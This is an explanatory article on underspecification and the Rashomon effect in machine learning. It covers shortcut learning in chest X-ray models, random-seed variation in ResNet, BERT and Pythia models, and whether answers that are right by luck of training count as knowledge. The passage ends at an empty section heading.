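# Underspecification, predictive multiplicity and luck in which model training selects

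## What does it mean for a model to be right by luck of training?

In machine learning, a computer uses examples to find a rule that connects inputs to answers. Engineers call this rule a model. A hospital might supply chest X-rays with its doctors' diagnoses and receive a model that predicts the diagnosis for new X-rays. Often more than one rule fits the examples. Engineers call a training process underspecified when it could return many different models that are equally good on the data used to check them. Which model it returns can depend on a number that somebody picked arbitrarily before training began. Some of these models may rely on signs of disease in the lung, and others on incidental details of how the hospital took its pictures.

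A hospital that ends up with a good model has, in some sense, been lucky. Philosophers have long held that being right by luck does not count as knowing. It is harder to say whether luck in training is the kind that rules out knowledge.

### Training, seeds and validation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The network in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had 6,963,081 of them. To train a network, the computer runs a batch of examples through it, compares the outputs with the correct answers, expresses the error as a single number and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers that number. This process, called gradient descent, is repeated over many passes through the data. Engineers choose some settings themselves, called hyperparameters,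 such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each shift. Zech and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.01, cut it tenfold after any pass that brought no improvement on held-back images, and stopped after three such passes.

Chance enters training through the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. The computer sets both using a sequence of random-looking numbers calculated from one initial number, the random seed. The same seed on the same equipment will ordinarily reproduce the same run, while a different seed changes both the starting weights and the order. There is no medical reason to prefer one seed to another. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) mentions hardware as another arbitrary influence of this kind.

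Engineers hold back some data to test whether a model has done more than memorise its training examples. Zech and colleagues put 70% of the patients from two of their hospital systems into the training set, used 10% to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and kept 20% for a final test. Many engineers use "validation" only for the 10% portion. Here it covers both held-back portions, because both come from the same source as the training data, and validation accuracy is the share of correct answers on held-back examples from that source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, liken a good validation result to a contract that covers the model's average performance on future data from the same source. It does not cover performance at a different hospital or how the model gets its answers.

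### Sound features and shortcuts

A feature is a property of the input that a model's answer can depend on. A sound feature predicts the right answer in the conditions where the model will be used. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably outside it.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three also work on held-back pictures with the same arrangement, so accuracy on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. The network had learned position, and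 when the researchers moved the stars and moons around, it did no better than guessing. Moving the shapes was a stress test, meaning a test on inputs chosen so that models relying on different features will behave differently.

The same thing has happened by accident with hospital data. Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. The researchers scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A rule that used only the hospital scored 0.861 on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images. A network trained on images from both scored 0.931 on held-out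 images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Another network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

That alone does not prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a clue, but an experiment in the same study comes closer. The researchers assembled training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on held-back images and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on held-back images and 0.641 at Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the network scored lower at Indiana than on held-back images with all four unequal training sets.

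In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) looked for the specific clues that COVID-19 detectors use. They rebuilt published detectors whose positive and negative training images came from separate collections, and found that the detectors lost half of their predictive performance on outside data. They then swapped the small markers that distinguish a patient's left from right between positive and negative images. This changed the model's output more than swapping random patches of the same size. They also warn that testing at a second hospital may miss some shortcuts, such as a clue to the patient's sex, because these may work there too.

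Newer and larger models still have this problem. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that artificially adds a disease to an X-ray, and reports likely shortcut learning in every model tested. For instance, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) concludes that pretrained image models need less data and perform better overall, but do not solve shortcut learning. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues found signs that MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text, responds to chest drains when the task is to detect a collapsed lung. Drains treat that condition, so a model that depends on them may miss patients who have not been treated yet. The evidence is tentative, because three of the five images they inspected by eye showed a drain that the label did not record.

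### When the seed decides

Some shortcuts are not a matter of luck. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model can come to depend on the wrong thing. In one, which they call a structural failure, the shortcut carries information that the sound features lack, so a model must use it to get the best possible validation score. Their example is a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. One would expect the same defect every time that model was trained. The failure in Zech and colleagues' unequal hospitals also looks structural, because the clue to the hospital raised the score on held-back images.

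When a task is underspecified, by contrast, a model can reach the top score by using sound features or a shortcut, and validation accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. Training therefore produces an arbitrary member of the set of near-equally accurate models, which statisticians call a Rashomon set. D'Amour and colleagues found that even training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models that rely on different shortcuts.

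In an invented example, a hospital trains a chest X-ray classifier 100 times to detect pneumonia, changing only the random seed. Every model scores 95% on validation data. Sixty rely on the appearance of the lung tissue, and the other forty rely on a mark left by one of the scanners, which happened to accompany disease in the training images. At a new hospital, the models that rely on tissue score 94% and those that rely on the mark score 55%. The first hospital can't use the identical validation scores to choose among the models, and the one it deploys happens to rely on lung tissue.

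The numbers are made up, but the scanner mark is plausible. Zech and colleagues discovered only after going through the images by hand that Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images carried distinctive text, and its pneumonia rate was 32.8%, compared with 41.1% on the wards.

Suppose the hospital drew its model at random. The average accuracy it could expect at the new hospital is then

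0.60 × 94% + 0.40 × 55% = 78.4%.

However, no model in the collection performs at that level. A tissue model would misdiagnose 60 of 1,000 new patients, a mark model would misdiagnose 450, and the draw determines which model is used.

The example simplifies reality in two ways. Real networks tend to mix features. DeGrave and colleagues, for instance, attributed a minority of their detectors' performance to genuine signs of COVID-19 and the rest to shortcuts. Real models also seldom tie exactly, but the example uses an exact tie to make clear that the hospital could not have picked the better model by looking harder at the scores.

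### True belief and knowledge

Suppose the deployed model's output is "pneumonia" and the patient does have pneumonia. Does anyone know from that output that the patient is ill?

A true belief is not enough for knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* gives the case of a card player who correctly guesses that the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck is the jack of hearts. He had a one in 32 chance of being right and did not know what the card was. The obvious fix is to require a good reason as well, which defines knowledge as justified true belief. Verhaegh's *Justified True Belief* (2025) disputes the common textbook claim that philosophers had always accepted this definition. It argues that in the early twentieth century many philosophers took knowledge and belief to be separate states of mind, and textbooks rarely tried to define knowledge. In 1963, the American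 philosopher Edmund Gettier challenged the definition with two cases of justified true belief that nearly everyone agrees are not knowledge. Cases of this type are now called Gettier cases.

The simplest of these cases is older than Gettier's paper. Cambridge University Press' *knowing what knowing is* (2018) traces it to a 1948 book by Bertrand Russell. Someone glances at a clock that shows 8:14 and believes that it is 8:14. The belief is justified, because the clock has always been dependable, and it is true, because the time is 8:14. But the clock stopped some time ago, and the person happened to look at the one moment of the morning when its hands were right. In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell says this person has a true belief about the time but does not know what time it is.

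One popular explanation is the safety condition, under which a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way. Looking at the stopped clock a minute later would have produced a false belief, so the belief about the time fails this condition.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, applies this condition to medical models. In his example, a hospital uses a COVID-19 detector that depends in part on the empty space above the patient's shoulders. He argues that even if the detector is usually right, its users may not know that a given answer is correct, because the answer rests on something unconnected with the disease. High accuracy alone can be very easy to achieve. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that never reports it is right 98% of the time. Some philosophers of computing reply that trust requires only reliability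 under real conditions. Vandenburgh answers that we ordinarily want knowledge before we stop investigating and act, and doctors act on diagnoses.

He also notices that the luck lies in a different place in each case. With the clock it lies in the surroundings, since consulting clocks is a good method and this one had broken. With his detector it lies in the method itself. In the invented hospital, the deployed model examines the lung, as it should, and the luck is not obviously in either place. It came earlier, when one seed rather than another produced the model and the hospital drew it from the hundred. Philosophers usually consider some luck harmless, such as the luck of having good eyesight, and one could argue that luck in training is harmless in the same way.

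### Three candidates for knowledge

So far, we have asked "is this knowledge?" without specifying whose. The invented hospital has three candidates, and their evidence and even their subject matter differ.

If the model's output expresses a belief about the patient, that belief depends on lung tissue, and one can ask whether the belief could easily have been false. Philosophers dispute whether models have beliefs, but doctors and developers certainly do, so the questions about the doctor and the developer arise either way.

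The doctor reads the model's answer and comes to believe that her patient has pneumonia. In her favour, the model responds to the state of the lungs, and does so about as well at the new hospital as at the old. But she would have trusted a mark model just as readily, since it would have come with the same 95% and she would have seen no difference.

The developer, here the hospital's engineering team, has to vouch that the model relies on sound features. A correct diagnosis for one patient or for fifty does little to establish that. Someone could know that this patient is ill without knowing how the model works, much as one can learn the time from a working clock without inspecting its mechanism. The team's only evidence is a validation score that all hundred runs achieved. If it concludes from that score that its deployed model is sound, it is correct, but the same reasoning would have led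 to a false conclusion about forty of the other models.

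## How can equally accurate models rely on different features?

The hospital's hundred tied models illustrate a problem that statisticians noticed long before today's neural networks. In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime agree on the facts but tell very different stories.

Breiman's simplest example is finding the best equation that uses only five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five. People usually choose the equation with the lowest error, but many others generally have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman gives three such equations, which together use 14 of the 30 variables. Only one variable appears in more than one equation, so the variables that seem to matter depend on which equation is chosen.

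Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three input variables, drawing new random starting weights each time. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on test data. D'Amour (2021) writes in *Revisiting Rashomon* that he and his colleagues had finished their large study of underspecification before he realised that Breiman had already run a small version of it.

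### The Rashomon set and underspecification

The definition of a Rashomon set needs a class of models F, a measure of error L and a tolerance ε. The class might be every function that a particular network can compute by changing its weights. If f* is the model in F with the lowest error, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

The set contains every model whose error is at most ε above the best. In the invented hospital, the best error is 5%, so if ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of 6% or less. If ε is zero, it contains only models with an error of exactly 5%.

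Researchers differ on which data to use when measuring a model's error, as *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) points out. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) use the training data in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) use held-out data in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, which has not yet been peer reviewed. Held-out data suit the hospital's problem better, because a network that had only memorised its training images would have almost no training error. Nobody can list the full set for a neural network, so Apicella and colleagues train many networks and keep those whose error is within ε of the lowest they found.

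Some tolerance is unavoidable, because validation sets are finite. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, its score on 1,000 random images will fall between about 93.6% and 96.4% in 19 samples out of 20, so a one-point gap between two models may be due to chance. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) therefore defines models as equally good when a statistical test finds no significant difference between them. Among these models, those that did well on the validation data often did worse on the test data, and vice versa.

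Underspecification, as D'Amour and colleagues define it, concerns only the models that a training pipeline (the whole procedure that turns data into a finished model) could return. A Rashomon set can also include models that no training run would reach. If gradient descent always arrived at the same member of a large set, the hospital would get the same model from every seed, so we can't tell from the size of the set whether different seeds produce different models.

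### Two features that always match

The smallest example needs only two features. Let x1 be the sound feature and x2 the shortcut, and let the right answer always be x1. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

prediction = w1·x1 + w2·x2.

Now suppose that x1 and x2 are equal in every training case. The prediction simplifies to (w1 + w2)·x1, which is correct whenever w1 + w2 = 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights therefore have zero training error. Their predictions differ on a case where x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The prediction is then w1, and the right answer is 1, so only the pair with w1 = 1 is correct.

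| Weights (w1, w2) | Error when x1 = x2 | Prediction when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (3, −2) | 0 | 3 |

The prediction for the new case is w1, and the training data allow any value of w1 as long as w1 + w2 = 1. More cases with x1 = x2 would only repeat that equation. A single case with x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and the answer 1 would force w1 to be 1 and therefore w2 to be 0. D'Amour and colleagues compare underspecification to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations.

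In the hospital, x1 could stand for visible disease in the lung tissue and x2 for the scanner mark. If each of the hospital's images has either both or neither, a model that relies on the tissue and a model that relies on the mark will agree on every validation image, including the ones they get wrong. For example, both will miss pneumonia that doesn't show in the tissue, because those images won't have the mark either. The models would differ only on images with diseased tissue alone or the mark alone, and the hospital has none of those.

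Real features seldom match perfectly. Suppose instead that the tissue always predicts the correct label and the mark disagrees with it in one image out of 100. The mark model then has an error of 1% and the tissue model has none. Both belong to the Rashomon set if ε is one percentage point, but only the tissue model does if ε is half a point. In a validation set of 1,000 images, the two models would differ on about ten.

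D'Amour and colleagues studied a case of near-matching features in genetics. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Many variants occur together so regularly that it is hard to tell from the data which of them affects the trait. Geneticists therefore commonly sort them into clusters and use one variant from each. D'Amour's team built 1,000 scores for the pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants, using records of mostly British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database. The scores performed about equally well on other people from the British group, but their performance varied far more on people outside it. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order in both and 0 would mean no relation. A standard tool's choice of variants did slightly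 better than random choices in the British group and no better outside it.

### An epidemic with two unknowns

The same thing can happen when a model has the right form and only its constants are unknown. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a textbook model of an epidemic, which divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infected and R who have recovered. The number of infected people changes at the rate

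dI/dt = β·(S/N)·I − I/D,

where β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. At the start of an epidemic almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)·I.

Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine that rate but not β and D separately, just as the matching features determined only the sum w1 + w2.

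The two constants matter later, when fewer people are left to infect. Infections peak when S has fallen to N/(βD). If nearly everyone could catch the disease at the start, the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD). The table gives this share for three epidemics in which infections initially grow at a rate of 0.1 a day.

| D (days) | β (per day) | β − 1/D | Infected at the peak, per million people |
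|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.10 | about 4,300 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | about 63,000 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | about 300,000 |

An analyst with only the early counts would have no reason to prefer one row to another, although the last peak is about 70 times as high as the first. D'Amour and colleagues ran a similar simulation. They generated the case counts from the model itself, so a perfect forecast was possible, then used gradient descent to estimate β and D from the early part. Changing only the initial guess for D produced a wide range of forecasts, including two that fitted the early data identically but whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

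Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence. Studies of the virus in patients help narrow down D, and surveys of how often people meet help narrow down β.

### When the shortcut has the better score

In the two-feature example and the simulated epidemic, a sound model scores as well as any other, but in a structural failure an unsound model scores higher. Suppose that the tissue in the hospital's images gives the right diagnosis 95% of the time and the scanner mark does so 99% of the time. The mark model is then four percentage points more accurate, and the tissue model drops out of the Rashomon set for any ε smaller than that difference. More images from the same hospital would only make the mark model's lead more certain. The ink in the skin-cancer images may have had this kind of advantage, because doctors could have drawn it using information that the photograph did not contain.

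Developers need to know which of these problems they have, because the remedies differ. If the pipeline is underspecified, they can add a requirement that favours the sound feature without lowering validation accuracy. If the failure is structural, a sound model will score worse on the existing validation data. Developers must then accept the lower score or collect different data, for example from several hospitals that differ in how strongly the shortcut correlates with the disease.

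D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure by retraining a model several times with small arbitrary changes and giving every version the same stress test. A structural failure should appear in every version, whereas underspecification should make the results vary. Variation is good evidence of underspecification, but uniform failure is weaker evidence of a structural problem, because gradient descent might produce a model that relies on a shortcut every time, even when a sound model would be equally accurate. If a shortcut improves accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, the failure is structural in principle, but a validation set of ordinary size would not reveal so small an advantage.

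### Number of models, answers and reasons

People often use "Rashomon effect" for several different things, three of which Apicella and colleagues distinguish. Solution-space multiplicity, which they measure by the size of the Rashomon set, means that many near-best models exist. Predictive multiplicity means that those models disagree on individual cases. Decision-basis multiplicity means that models that give the same answer rely on different features.

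The size of a Rashomon set doesn't determine how much its models disagree or whether they use the same features. In the two-feature example, the Rashomon set on validation data is infinite and its models never disagree, even though (1, 0) and (0, 1) have no feature in common. A set of just two models, each 95% accurate, can disagree on up to 10% of cases if they make mistakes on different cases. In trained networks, Apicella and colleagues found that changing the starting weights often gave smaller Rashomon sets than changing the order of the data, but more disagreement within them.

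Measuring how much a model relies on a feature is harder than measuring disagreement between models, which only requires comparing their answers. One method is to scramble a variable, so that each person receives somebody else's value, and see how much the model's error grows. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, did this with models that use people's credit histories to predict whether they will default on a loan. Three of the models were between 72% and 74% accurate, a spread no larger than the uncertainty in the figures. One, built from many decision trees, relied mainly on an external estimate of the borrower's risk, and scrambling that variable raised its error by 18%. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables much as the two-feature model does, relied mainly on how much of their available credit people were using. Scrambling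 this variable raised the regression's error by 23% but did not affect the third model, which relied most on the number of recent credit enquiries.

These figures are averages over many borrowers, so they do not show that the models relied on different features to reach the same answer about the same person. Apicella and colleagues test this directly, using pairs of networks that give the same answer for the same input. They use attribution methods to score how much each feature contributed, then count how many of the top-scoring features the two networks share. Little overlap suggests that the networks relied on different features, but the researchers caution that attribution scores do not establish what causes a network's answer.

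### Noise in the data and the size of the model

Some data allow many more near-best models than others. One reason is noise, meaning that the input does not fully determine the right answer. For example, a prisoner's file does not settle whether he will commit another crime within two years of release. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, added noise to 12 data sets by flipping up to a quarter of the labels at random. They listed every small decision tree whose error was close to the lowest. As noise increased, the number of such trees grew on average, and in most of the data sets the trees also disagreed more.

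The increase in disagreement makes sense, because two models can disagree on a case only if at least one of them is wrong. Semenova and colleagues turn this into an upper limit. If e is the lowest error plus ε, the average disagreement in the Rashomon set, with each distinct pattern of answers counted once, is at most

2e(1 − e) + 2ε.

With ε at one percentage point, the limit is about 13% when the best model has an error of 5%, and about 45% when it has an error of 30%. The actual value can be lower, and the researchers acknowledge that their evidence for a link between noise and larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

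Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that the Rashomon effect may be weaker where there is little noise. Her example is image recognition, where a picture of a chair always contains a chair. D'Amour sees the opposite trend. He writes that image and language models became more accurate by growing larger, but they often turn out to use shortcuts, even though greater accuracy might have been expected to force them towards the sound features.

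The two views are easier to reconcile because clean labels limit how often accurate models can disagree on data from the training source, but not which features the models use to reach their shared answers. The two-feature example has no noise and still has infinitely many perfect solutions. Low noise does not guarantee a small Rashomon set either. Rudin and colleagues mention a collection of handwritten digits that has little noise but that almost any method can classify well, because the digits look so different from one another. They also note that labels calculated without noise from a complicated formula can leave very few good models.

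Model size also matters. Many modern networks are overparameterised, which means that they have more weights than training examples. D'Amour and colleagues say that such a problem is inherently underspecified, just as one equation cannot fix two weights. In all 52 data sets that Semenova, Rudin and Parr examined, moving to more complex models lowered the best error at first. The best error then levelled off, and the share of models that belonged to the Rashomon set shrank because the larger classes added bad models faster than good ones. The number of models in the set can still grow while their share shrinks. If a larger class contains all the old models and its best error is no lower, every old member of the Rashomon set is still in it, and new ones may join.

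Counting the weight settings that perform well can exaggerate how much models differ, since two units in a network can swap places, along with their weights, without changing its outputs. D'Amour and colleagues therefore studied the behaviour of overparameterised models, using a simplified network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so that training adjusts only the second layer. Two such networks with different first layers had practically the same error on data like the training data. A small shift in the inputs, designed to harm one of the networks, roughly tripled that network's error and left the other's almost unchanged.

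## How much does the random seed change what a model does?

Researchers measure the effect of the seed as described above, by retraining a model many times with only the seed changed and giving every version the same stress test. Seed luck is the dependence of a model's features on the seed, or on another arbitrary choice that doesn't show up in validation accuracy.

When a stress test is small, a few hard images can move a model's score by several points, so some spread in the scores is expected. D'Amour and colleagues therefore check that the spread is large compared with the spread in validation scores, that validation scores do not predict it, and that it reflects consistent differences between the models.

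### Photographs and medical images

D'Amour's team trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Validation accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The team also tested the models on corrupted copies of the validation photographs. On heavily pixelated copies, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times that on the original photographs. Validation accuracy did not reliably predict which runs would be most accurate on the corrupted copies.

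The team also tested a larger model called BiT. Engineers often pretrain a model on a large general collection of data, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task they care about. All 30 BiT models started from the same pretrained network and differed only in their fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy for both groups, with standard deviations in percentage points in brackets. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

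| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 models | 30 BiT models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Pixelation lowered the average accuracy of the ResNet-50 models by 56 points, and every model did badly, because the seed shifted each one only a few points above or below the new average. In the invented hospital, some models kept nearly all of their accuracy at the new site, while the others lost 40 points. A hospital choosing among 50 models like these ResNets would have had no good one to pick.

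Models with similar accuracy can also differ in their individual answers. On ObjectNet, pairs of ResNet-50 models disagreed on an average of 51% of the photographs, compared with 24.5% for ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. Some increase is unsurprising, because models that are usually wrong can give different wrong answers.

The medical experiments were smaller. D'Amour's team fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights at that stage. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. The models' scores varied more on the fifth camera than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the researchers calculated that the smaller sample alone would be unlikely to produce a gap this large (p = 0.007).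 In a closer comparison of two of the models, their predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well for the four familiar cameras, but clearly differed in accuracy for the new one. This is the nearest real counterpart to the hospital's scanner mark, although ten models is a small group and the test does not show which features of the photographs caused the differences.

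The evidence on skin is weaker. The researchers fine-tuned ten classifiers of skin conditions and compared their accuracy within four skin types. Accuracy seemed to vary more between models for types II and IV than overall. To see how much variation chance could produce, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels many times. The variation was as large as they had observed in 29% of shuffles for type II and 3% for type IV. If the four tests are independent, the probability that at least one result would be as unusual as type IV's by chance is about 1 − 0.97⁴, or 11%. The researchers call these results exploratory.

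The same study's genetic risk scores, described earlier, show a similar kind of luck, although the arbitrary choice was of genetic variants rather than a seed.

### A hundred versions of BERT

The best-known early experiment on language used BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Between runs, they changed only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-back examples, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the answers on average.

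The researchers suspected that such models assume the second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all its words, which is usually true in the training data. The stress test included pairs for which this rule fails. For example, "the lawyer visited the doctor" doesn't follow from "the doctor visited the lawyer", though both use the same words. On pairs with the subject and object swapped, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. On the wider category of pairs that share their words but differ in structure, it ranged from 5% to 55%. The models were reasonably consistent on the other five main categories.

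The best of these models was therefore only slightly better than chance on the wider category. No seed produced a model that handled word order reliably in all cases, so the experiment is better evidence that seeds change how much a model relies on a shortcut than that some seeds avoid it. Later work suggests that the models also differ in kind. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a study by Juneja and colleagues of the same 100 models. The models that did relatively well on the shared-word pairs and the models that failed were in separate basins, which are regions of low-error weight settings divided by settings with higher error.

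D'Amour and colleagues also repeated the pretraining, training a 340-million-weight version of BERT five times and fine-tuning each result 20 times per task. On one task, rating how similar two sentences are, the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. For the stress test, the researchers had the models compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man and about a woman. The correlation between a profession's rated closeness to "woman" and the share of its workers who are women ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others.

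The other task was to work out who a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a similarly wide range, 0.31 to 0.55, among different types of model. Accuracy on either task was only weakly related to how much a model relied on gender, with rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08.

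Models that came from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, particularly on pronouns. A developer who downloads a pretrained model and fine-tunes it 20 times will therefore see only part of the possible variation, because all 20 versions share the same pretraining seed.

### Starting weights, data order and dropout

A seed usually controls several sources of chance together. Apicella and colleagues separated three of them: the starting weights, the order of the data, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training (half of them, in this experiment). For each of five data sets, they trained one pool of 100 networks for each source, holding the other two fixed, and another pool in which all three varied. They used small, simple networks for the three data sets that were tables of numbers, and a network designed for pictures for the two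 that were collections of small images.

On the tabular data, varying the starting weights produced the most disagreement and the least overlap in the features that attribution methods ranked highest. Varying everything gave much the same results as varying only the starting weights. On the images, the three sources of variation had more similar effects. The study can't show whether the images or the network caused this, because it used each type of network on only one type of data.

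Models disagreed much more on some tasks than on others. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, at least two models in the Rashomon set gave different answers for as many as half of the test images. The standard deviation of accuracy in these pools was no more than half a percentage point. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothes, the share of images with conflicting answers was typically below 20%. This measure counts an image even if only one model's answer differs, so it overstates how often two particular models disagree. Two models that are each 86% accurate, roughly the average on CIFAR-10, can disagree on at most 28% of the images.

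The attribution results are harder to interpret. Different attribution methods often highlight different features for the same network and input, so low overlap between two networks may partly reflect an unstable method. Apicella and colleagues found similar patterns with all four methods they used, which makes it less likely that one faulty method explains the result. But an attribution map can't show whether a feature is reliable. It might show that two X-ray models both depend on the corner of the image, but not whether the token in that corner accompanies disease at another hospital. They did not run a stress test to check this.

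### Pretraining a language model again

The language models behind chatbots learn mainly by predicting the next token, a word or part of one, in a huge collection of text. Repeating this training with different seeds is expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the broadest public attempt, a set of 50 training runs covering five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. Every run used the same 300-billion-token collection of English text, but the seed changed the starting weights and how documents were shuffled and packed together.

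With most seeds, models of the same size reached about the same accuracy on standard tests and went through the same phases of learning at about the same time. In two runs, both at 410 million weights, the training error suddenly jumped and accuracy ended up well below that of the other eight runs at that size. Statistics of their weights began to diverge long before the test scores dropped, but the researchers could not predict final performance reliably until about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps were complete. Although these two runs were unlucky, they are not examples of seed luck as defined above, because a developer would notice the poor scores and discard them.

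Individual answers were less stable than average accuracy. The researchers compared multiple-choice answers across seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If questions have four options and each model chooses each option equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Small models get many of these questions wrong, so their answers can often differ.

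The seeds also differed on tests of gender bias, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to the tests, some of which are short or badly written. For the same reason, some of the difference D'Amour found between the five pretrained BERTs on StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes, may be noise. Their scores differed by up to 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on StereoSet's public ranking.

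Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five seeds of each PolyPythias size to compare the models' full predictions, including the probabilities of tokens that they rank low. Suppose that two models have read the same text, and that p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities they assign to the next token s. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

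KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) · log( p(s) / q(s) ),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero if the predictions are identical. If one model gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and the other gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The researchers averaged this quantity over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of text.

They found that the similarity between models trained with different seeds rose and fell during training. All the models began by giving nearly equal probability to every token. They became more similar until about step 256, as each learned how common different words are, and then less similar until about step 2,000, as they started to use the context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ones ended about as different from each other as they had been at the start.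 One seed was an outlier at the largest size, which should, if anything, have made the large models look less alike.

The average also hides differences between types of words. Models from different seeds agreed closely on common words and on function words such as "the", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they differed more at the end of training than at the beginning. Fehlauer and colleagues tested no models with more than 410 million weights.

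The seed can leave detectable differences even between models that behave alike. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained models on exactly the same data and could still tell which model had written a text, in some cases when only the seed differed. Tong et al. (2026), in *SeedPrints*, report that a model's random starting weights make it favour some outputs before it has learned anything, and that this bias stays statistically detectable throughout pretraining and later adaptation. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes the bias as a preference for particular tokens, which could be used to identify a model's origin. However, a statistical test can detect differences too slight to affect anyone who uses the model, and a faint preference for some tokens does not show whether a model diagnoses pneumonia from features of the lung or of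 the scanner.

### Abilities that only some runs acquire

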